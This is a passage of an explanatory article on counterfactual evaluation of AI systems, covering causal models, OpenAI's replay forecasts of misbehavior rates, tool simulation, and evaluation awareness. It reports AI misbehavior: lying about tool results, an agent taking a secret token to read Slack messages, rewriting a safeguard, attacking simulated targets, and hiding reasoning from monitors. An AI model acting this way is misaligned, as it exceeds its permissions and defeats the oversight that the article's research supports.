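# Counterfactual evaluation of AI behavior with learned causal models of the deployment environment

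## The question and the causal terms it needs

Counterfactual evaluation of an AI system is an attempt to estimate, from existing data, how the system would behave in conditions that have not yet occurred and what effects its behavior would have. Developers want such estimates before a release, while they can still change the system or hold it back. One approach is to learn a causal model of the deployment environment and use it to answer "what if" questions. The deployment environment is everything outside the AI system that shapes its inputs and the effects of its outputs, including users, tools, other software, and institutions. The concepts come from causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies cause and effect.

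Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives health advice. Until now only adults have used it. The company has stored the conversations, and from follow-up surveys it knows how some of the users fared. It now plans two changes at once: a new language model (the candidate model) will replace the old one, and the service will open to teenagers. Before going ahead, the company might ask:

- How would the candidate answer the messages that adults have already sent?
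- What would then happen to those adults?
- What would happen to teenagers?
- One woman followed the old model's advice to wait out a stomach ache and ended up in surgery with a burst appendix. Would she have been spared if the candidate had answered her?

The questions get harder in that order. The company can find out how the candidate would answer stored messages by running it on them. To predict what would follow, the company has to know how people would react to replies they have never received. For teenagers, it has to know this about people who appear nowhere in its records. The woman's case happened once, under the old model, so nobody can observe how it would have gone with a different one.

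Good replies from a language model can still lead to poor results in health advice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given a single, complete prompt written by doctors, 83% with messages written by patients, and 64% when patients' messages were spread over several turns. People who used the models and drew their own conclusions were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute about 31 points of the drop to the form of the conversations and about 30 to what users did with the answers. The second figure is what remained after subtracting the first, so it also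 includes the effect of any other differences between the trial and the earlier tests. Raman and colleagues caution that the numbers may not apply in other settings.

A randomized experiment, with half of the users on each version, can show how a new model affects people. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing, note in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that such an experiment needs a finished implementation, typically takes a couple of months, and competes with other experiments for limited traffic. In a health service, it also exposes people to the harm being studied. These drawbacks are the reason for trying to estimate the effect from existing data.

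### Structural causal models and do(x)

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background factors. In the formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts: the background variables, the variables inside the model, one function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A small version for the health assistant could look like this:

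$$
\begin{aligned}
c &\leftarrow f_c(u, \varepsilon_1) && \text{the user's message} \\
r &\leftarrow f_r(c, \varepsilon_2) && \text{the assistant's reply} \\
b &\leftarrow f_b(c, r, u, \varepsilon_3) && \text{what the user does next} \\
y &\leftarrow f_y(b, u, \varepsilon_4) && \text{harm (1) or no harm (0)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $u$ stands for the user's circumstances, such as age, the actual illness, and whatever the user did not think to type. Each $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. The arrows run one way, so changing the message can change the reply, but rewriting a stored reply does not change the message that came before it.

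Bottou and colleagues wrote down eight such equations for Bing's advertisements, running from the user's intent to the revenue. They knew six of the functions because Microsoft's engineers had built them. They did not know the other two, which produce the user's query and clicks, because these depend on the user's behavior, which the engineers did not design.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the mechanism that produces it, and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. The notation do(*x*) stands for the simplest case, which replaces a variable's equation with a constant. Releasing the candidate model instead replaces $f_r$ with a new function and leaves $f_c$, $f_b$ and $f_y$ unchanged. Opening the service to teenagers changes the distribution of $u$, and perhaps also the functions that turn a worry into a message and a reply into an action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from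 Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines a shift between two environments in this way, as a difference in one or more of the functions or in the background factors that feed into them.

### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about such a model into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

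Association concerns how well one observation predicts another. An example is the share of users who came to harm among the stored conversations in which the assistant advised waiting. This is $P(y \mid r)$, and the company can count it. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, such as the share of users who would come to harm if the assistant gave that advice to everyone, $P(y \mid do(r))$, or if the candidate wrote all the replies. A counterfactual in the strict sense concerns how a particular case, such as that of the woman with the burst appendix, would have gone had something been different. People also use the word more loosely. Bottou and colleagues use it for the question of how Bing would have performed had a different model been in place while the data came in, but the answer is an average over traffic, which belongs to the level of intervention. "Counterfactual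 evaluation" mostly has this loose sense.

Answers at different levels can support opposite decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues built a small artificial population in which 74% of patients who took a certain drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40% would survive if no one were. Physicians prescribed the drug to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all had a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helped resistant patients and killed the rest. Because the equations are known, the strict counterfactuals can also be calculated. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The physicians were choosing well, and giving everyone the drug because of the raw survival rates would have killed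 many of the patients they left untreated. The same pattern could occur with a health assistant. If the old model gave the advice "wait and see" mostly to people with mild complaints, the advice will look safe in the logs, and so will a candidate model that gives it to everybody.

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that data from a lower level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one. "Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

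The assistant example illustrates part of the proof. For any set of logs in which the variables are related, we can write a second model in which one hidden factor produces the messages, the replies and the harms, and none of these affects another. This model generates exactly the same logs, but in it, changing the replies would not affect the messages or the harms. Nobody believes this about health advice, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the logs, so an evaluator who relies on them is adding an assumption.

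The step from experiments to strict counterfactuals fails in a similar way, as an example adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Suppose the company did run a randomized trial and found that half the users came to harm under each model, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Perhaps the same half would come to harm under either model, or perhaps one half would come to harm only under the old model and the other half only under the candidate. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, however many users took part. For a user who came to harm under the old model, the probability that she would have avoided harm under the candidate is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

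When the harm rates differ, a trial does narrow the answer. Suppose 10 users in 100 come to harm under the old model and 4 in 100 under the candidate. Of the 10, at most 4 would also have come to harm under the candidate, so it would have spared at least 6. The probability that the candidate would have spared a randomly chosen user harmed by the old model is therefore between 60% and 100%. The ends of this range are called identification bounds. The range contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions, and a larger trial would not narrow it further.

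The theorem rules out drawing higher-level conclusions from lower-level data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of the field consists of results on what one can conclude from lower-level data plus partial knowledge of the mechanisms, such as which variables can affect which.

### What data can settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. If two models satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but give different values for the quantity, we can't determine which value is correct by collecting more of that data. Sampling error is a separate problem, which comes from seeing only some of the cases and shrinks as more come in. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and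 colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI testing. Suppose a language model that prefers long answers does the grading, and there are no human grades to correct it by. Grading another million answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias toward long answers.

Confounding is a common reason why a quantity is not identifiable, and a classic medical case that Bottou and colleagues retell shows both the trouble and the cure. Surgeons removed kidney stones by open surgery with 78% success and by a less invasive method with 83%. For small stones, however, open surgery did better (93% against 87%), and for large stones it did better again (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly kept the less invasive method for small stones, which are easier to treat. Since the size of the stone is on record, one can correct for it by averaging the success rate for each size over all patients:

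$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

where $x$ is the treatment and $z$ the size. On the published counts this gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the other method, so the two figures change places.

The correction works only if $z$ covers everything that matters. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action taken and the outcome. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write out what goes wrong. In the notation of the assistant:

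$$
\begin{aligned}
E[y \mid c, r] &= \sum_u E[y \mid c, r, u]\; P(u \mid c, r) \\
E[y \mid c, do(r)] &= \sum_u E[y \mid c, r, u]\; P(u \mid c)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line, which is what the logs contain, differs in its last factor from the bottom line, which is what the evaluator wants. If certain replies went mainly to people in a certain hidden condition, the users who received them are unrepresentative, and their outcomes partly reflect that condition.

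AI logs also have confounders. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models. If it sends the hard queries to the largest model, that model will have the worst record, though it might well have done better than the others on the same queries.

Overlap requires every situation and action that matters for the target to occur in the data with positive probability. The formal definition of identifiability in Bareinboim and colleagues includes a similar requirement. The health company violates it twice, because the candidate will write replies that the old model would never have written and the records include no teenagers. These cases have no observed outcome rate to put into the formulas. The formulas still apply to cases that are merely rare, but Bottou and colleagues point out that they can then amplify errors in the estimates put into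 them. The need for overlap also limits importance weights, which reuse the outcomes of old replies according to how likely the candidate would have been to give them.

### Where the uncertainty sits for AI systems

Unlike most objects of causal inference, such as drugs or advertisements, a candidate AI system can be run as often as evaluators like, on any context they can write down. They can therefore sample from the function $f_r$ even if it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, uses this access in a method known as replay, which gives candidate models the opening part of stored conversations and collects the next reply.

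A second advantage is that complete logs rule out hidden confounding of the model's reply. A doctor sees the patient's face and may act on something that never reaches the file, whereas a language model's reply depends on the input it received and on random sampling. If the company has kept the whole input, hidden features of the user can have influenced the reply only through that recorded input. Hidden confounding returns when the logs are incomplete, for example because a router used account data that nobody stored or the assistant carried over notes from earlier sessions. Even complete logs don't remove hidden confounding of things that users decide for themselves, such as whether to follow the advice.

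That leaves the environment as the main unknown. Researchers cannot run experiments on a million teenagers at will. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) stresses that conversation history alone does not identify the process that generates the user's next input, because that input may depend on the user's choices, the model's replies, the interface and the user's task.

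### The argument behind a pre-release estimate

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each context. Write $\pi(r \mid c)$ for the candidate's policy, and mark with a star whatever belongs to the target deployment. For a single exchange, the rate of harm after release is then

$$P^*(y=1) = \sum_{c,\,r} P^*(c)\;\pi(r \mid c)\;P^*(y=1 \mid c, do(r))$$

The factors are how often each message arrives, how the candidate answers it, and how often that answer ends in harm. Anyone who announces an estimate of this rate before release is relying, openly or otherwise, on an argument of the following form:

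1. The candidate behaves in the test as it would in use.
2. The contexts in the test match those of the target deployment.
3. The model of the environment continues correctly once the candidate's outputs replace the old ones.
4. The evaluators measure the outcomes correctly.
5. Therefore the estimated rate is near the true one.

There are reasons to doubt each of the four premises. On premise 1, Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. When this happens, the test samples a policy other than $\pi$.

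Premise 2 clearly fails if the company tests on adults' messages and releases to teenagers. It is also less independent of premise 3 than it appears in the formula. From the second turn of a conversation onward, the context includes the candidate model's own earlier replies, so the distribution of contexts depends on that model. An assistant that asks more questions than its predecessor will get longer messages, which the predecessor's logs will not contain.

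Premise 3 usually relies on what Bottou and colleagues call an isolation assumption, that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others. Their equations for Bing described a single page of results, so they left out users who learned to ignore advertisements or moved to a competitor after seeing enough irrelevant ones. The researchers accepted the assumption as true only up to a point, and advised measuring other quantities alongside revenue, such as human ratings of relevance, to notice when it was failing. The assumption may also fail for the health assistant, since people may stop consulting it if its answers alarm them, or stop consulting their doctors if the answers soothe them.

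On premise 4, the harm that matters is often slow or expensive to observe, so evaluators measure a substitute. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers had a higher opinion of notes written with a language model's help but did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. Automated grading can also be badly wrong. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment on 4,961 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena in which confidence intervals computed from a grader's raw scores never contained the reference value. Calibrating the scores against a smaller set of reference labels, and accounting for the uncertainty of that step, raised the share of intervals that contained it to about 95%, which is the rate such intervals should achieve. The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-5, so the experiment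 measured agreement between a cheap judge and an expensive one and could not detect mistakes common to both.

Raman and colleagues separate assumptions that one can check by comparing conversations from those that require data on what people did and how they fared. Premise 2 can be checked by comparing conversations. Most of premise 4 requires outcome data, as does the part of premise 3 about what users do after they close the window. A company that stores only text can therefore improve its test for years without learning whether those parts hold.

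An accurate forecast also doesn't show that all the premises are true. Williams and colleagues observed that errors from different sources can have opposite signs and partly cancel. An estimate can therefore be close to the true rate for one release even though two of its premises are false, then miss at the next release, when the errors happen to have the same sign.

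## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues applied replay to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, under the name deployment simulation, and compared the resulting forecasts with how the models behaved after release. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
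2. Let the candidate write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies, with an automated audit, for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehavior and have a language model apply it to the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

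The instructions have to stay the same between steps 4 and 5. Otherwise a developer could make a poor forecast look accurate by changing what counts as misbehavior.

In the health assistant's logs, a man might describe a rash, get advice from the old model to try a cream, and ask whether the cream is safe with his blood pressure tablets. Replay gives the candidate model this conversation, including the old model's advice, and records its answer to his question. The man's next message in the logs can't be used in the test because he was responding to the old model's answer.

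In causal terms, replay is an intervention on one mechanism. The contexts keep the distribution they had under the old model *Y*, and the policy of the candidate *X* replaces the old policy. Let $g(c,r)$ be 1 if the grader flags reply $r$ in context $c$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forecast} &= \sum_{c,\,r} P_Y(c)\;\pi_X(r \mid c)\;g(c,r) \\
\text{rate after release} &= \sum_{c,\,r} P_X(c)\;\pi_X(r \mid c)\;g(c,r)
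\end{aligned}
$$

If the candidate behaves the same way in the test as in deployment, only the first factor differs. The evaluators generate the candidate's replies instead of looking for similar ones in the logs, so it doesn't matter that the candidate writes things the old model would never have written.

Neither line contains the harm $y$. Replay could show that the candidate would have told the woman with the stomach ache to go to a hospital, but not whether she would have gone. Replay also covers only one reply. Going further requires a language model to simulate the user, and in preliminary experiments Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. The prefixes also come from people who were talking to the old model, so they don't reflect any change in what users ask for.

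### The forecasts and two simple rivals

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

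They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violence, or replies that feed a user's delusions. The other nine concern misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The misalignment categories refine a list from a post on "production evaluations" that three members of the team had published in December 2025. In one category, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

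The GPT-5.4 forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning the team finalized them before looking at the rates they were trying to predict. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two methods that take less work. One assumes that each category's rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety document published with the model, that error rates on this test do not represent average traffic. To forecast rates in use, the researchers therefore fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' test scores to their rates in use. The test covers only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine concern harmful content.

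Replay was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall when the change was large. Over three successive releases, those nine categories gave 27 changes to predict, and in 13 of them the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model had failed any test prompts, so the test gave no direction. Replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where replay predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is little better than chance.

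Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5×, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some of the behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well.

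The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from exact to badly wrong. The table shows eight of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
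| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall to a sixth of its previous rate, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

### Against the previous model's rate

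Along with the forecasts, and before seeing any outcomes, the team registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. The test scores a forecast rate $p$ by how probable it makes the observed count, $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

Replay had the lower (better) loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Common behaviors have the most weight in this average. Replay did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts, and these differences roughly canceled out. Its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

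Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates had changed more. Measured by the ratio of forecast to actual rate, it beat the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that had changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the nine others. But this comparison favors replay, because using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, and its error is exactly the size of the change. Selecting the categories with large changes therefore selects those where the previous rate did badly.

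A developer deciding on a release sees only the forecasts and doesn't yet know which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. Four of those rates then changed by at least that much in the expected direction, and one fell by less than forecast. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) were forecast to fall but rose. Part of the trouble is that replay tends to get some levels wrong for every model, so the predictions of direction are based on comparing the old model's replay with the new model's. For harassment in GPT-5.1, replay got the direction right but underestimated both rates, giving 27.5 for the old model and 38.6 for the new one when the actual rates were 32.0 and 70.4.

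The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The table gives the *p*-value for the comparison between replay and Challenging Prompts at each stage, which is the probability of a result at least this favorable to replay if replay had no real advantage.

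| Stage | Replay against the previous rate | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues write that nobody should call it confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not clearly better than either alternative.

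### Where the errors came from

After release, the researchers could run one more replay. They gave GPT-5.4 the prefixes of its own conversations and had it write the next reply again. If replay reproduced the live product perfectly, the rate of misbehavior in these new replies would match the rate in the real ones, apart from chance. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

$$
\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes}}{\text{replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes}}}_{\text{prefix shift}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\text{replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes}}{\text{actual}}}_{\text{environment fidelity}}
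$$

The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations, with the model and test setup held constant, and the second measures the effect of the setup. If one factor is 2 and the other is one half, two substantial errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

Differences between the test setup and real deployment caused the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by 21×, so the setup must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies with different software from that behind ChatGPT, which they have since changed. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser tool, so it can only occur at a realistic rate if the test reproduces that tool accurately.

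The small effect of the prefixes is encouraging because the 2.5× factor covers more than a change in what people ask about. GPT-5.4's prefixes also contain its own earlier replies and users' responses to them, so the factor includes much of the feedback between model and user. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a sudden jump in capabilities. Opening a chatbot to teenagers would also cause a larger shift than any in this study.

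The age of the prefixes may matter too. For a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the standing instructions while the models were in use may explain some of the weekly variation. Even so, the researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of a long window.

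Neither factor includes the grader's errors. The same graders produce the forecast and the "actual" rate, so the two will still agree if the graders miss half the cases in both. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they state that the rates refer to what these graders flag. For several kinds of misalignment, the grader also has to read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, so a model that stopped writing down its intentions would seem to improve.

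The audit for unlisted misbehavior has had only one real test. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it when run afterwards on a simulated release of that model. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it could have missed behaviors too rare to show up in a sample of that size.

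### Simulating the tools

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, often hundreds of times in one task. To replay such a task, evaluators need the files and services as they were at the time. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would solve this but could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model produce the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, replaying work done by GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 played the tools, with four aids:

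- the record of the original run, so that a repeated command gets the same result and failures recur where they originally happened
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation used none of the aids, and in 49.5% when it used all four. Random guessing would give 50%. As a further check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and got rates of misbehavior close to the real ones.

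At 49.5%, GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference, but a stronger judge might. The record of the original run also helps least when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Those are the tasks where the model's behavior is new and evaluators most need the simulation to be accurate.

OpenAI has since made replay part of its release process. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on traffic resembling real use. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags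 at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that was blocking a deployment.

Running both models on the same tasks removes differences in workload, which would distort a comparison of their records in real use. The result is still only relative to Sol, which was not an especially cautious model. In agentic coding tests, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it still did so rarely. The counts are also small. If the flags are independent, the counts are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The simulation was also less convincing than before, with GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge,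 taking the replayed run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs.

A more serious problem is that the monitor reads the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to Astra revealing less, and replay can't distinguish this from better behavior. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about the risk of using Astra inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

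### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

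*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and examined where it fails. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones when the rates span four orders of magnitude, but not to predict whether a problem's rate will double. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they predate that model by more than a year. However, errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport its work on a long task.

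Auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Because WildChat is public, it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. Behavior in everyday chats may therefore help predict high-stakes behavior, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common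 faults such as made-up facts drive Petri's overall scores too. In case an OpenAI judge favored OpenAI models, they repeated the ranking with another judge, o3, and it barely changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the repetition can't rule out such a bias.

### Whether the model notices

Replay has an advantage over invented test questions if models can't recognize it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, meaning signs that it recognizes or suspects a test, in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation looked like a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the conversation was an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

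| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation looks like a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The ordinary tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that looked like tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

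In these measurements GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast the candidate model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that. The forecast for GPT-5.4 gives some reassurance. Its chain of thought mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, and 2.2 times in real use. All three rates in the table are a little lower in replay than in real use. A possible explanation, from a comment under the forum version of the study by Williams and colleagues, is that failing tools and other surprises make models wonder whether they are in a test, and these seem to occur less often in replay without simulated tools.

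In the later Codex replay for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so 0.76% is an imperfect baseline, and OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6% result from the realism test. It also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in replay and real use. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check covers only awareness that a model writes down. The news site Transformer points out that Astra verbalizes less than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher.

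Even so, 9.6% is low compared with the rates in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only a few days for testing, low rates of misbehavior were little evidence for or against the model's alignment.

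Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which language models simulated every tool and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on real systems. But models from other developers have mistaken real systems for simulations and then attacked them. The institute is running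 further experiments to measure how much this suspicion affects Astra's behavior.

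## Estimating outcomes from another system's logs

Replay doesn't show how users would react to the candidate model's replies or what harm might follow. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate these outcomes by using outcomes collected under one policy, the logging policy, to predict the results of another. Websites used it well before today's chatbots to estimate how many clicks a new way of choosing advertisements or news stories would have produced.

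### Reweighting at Bing

Bottou and colleagues point out that replay works only if we know every function between the change and the outcome. At Bing, they did not know the function that determines users' clicks. Reweighting avoids this problem by using the clicks that really happened. It gives each logged page more weight if the new system would have produced it more often than the old one, and less weight if less often. The calculation needs only the probabilities of the part that changes, because everything else, including the users' behavior, cancels out. This requires the old system to have varied its behavior at random. If it always made the same choice in the same situation, the log has no data on the alternatives.

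To test the method, the researchers randomized one setting of Bing's advertising system. An advertisement needs a minimum score, the reserve, to appear in the prominent area above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers collected 22 million pages over five weeks and estimated what would have happened with reserves about 18% lower. A second group of pages ran with the lower reserves during the same weeks, and the estimates closely matched its results. With the randomization, pages showed slightly more prominent advertisements, but neither clicks nor revenue changed significantly.

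The conditions were favorable. Only one number changed, and it stayed well inside the range that the random multipliers had covered. Bing also assigned page views to the groups regardless of who was viewing them, so the comparison could not detect gradual changes in users' habits.

### Three estimators

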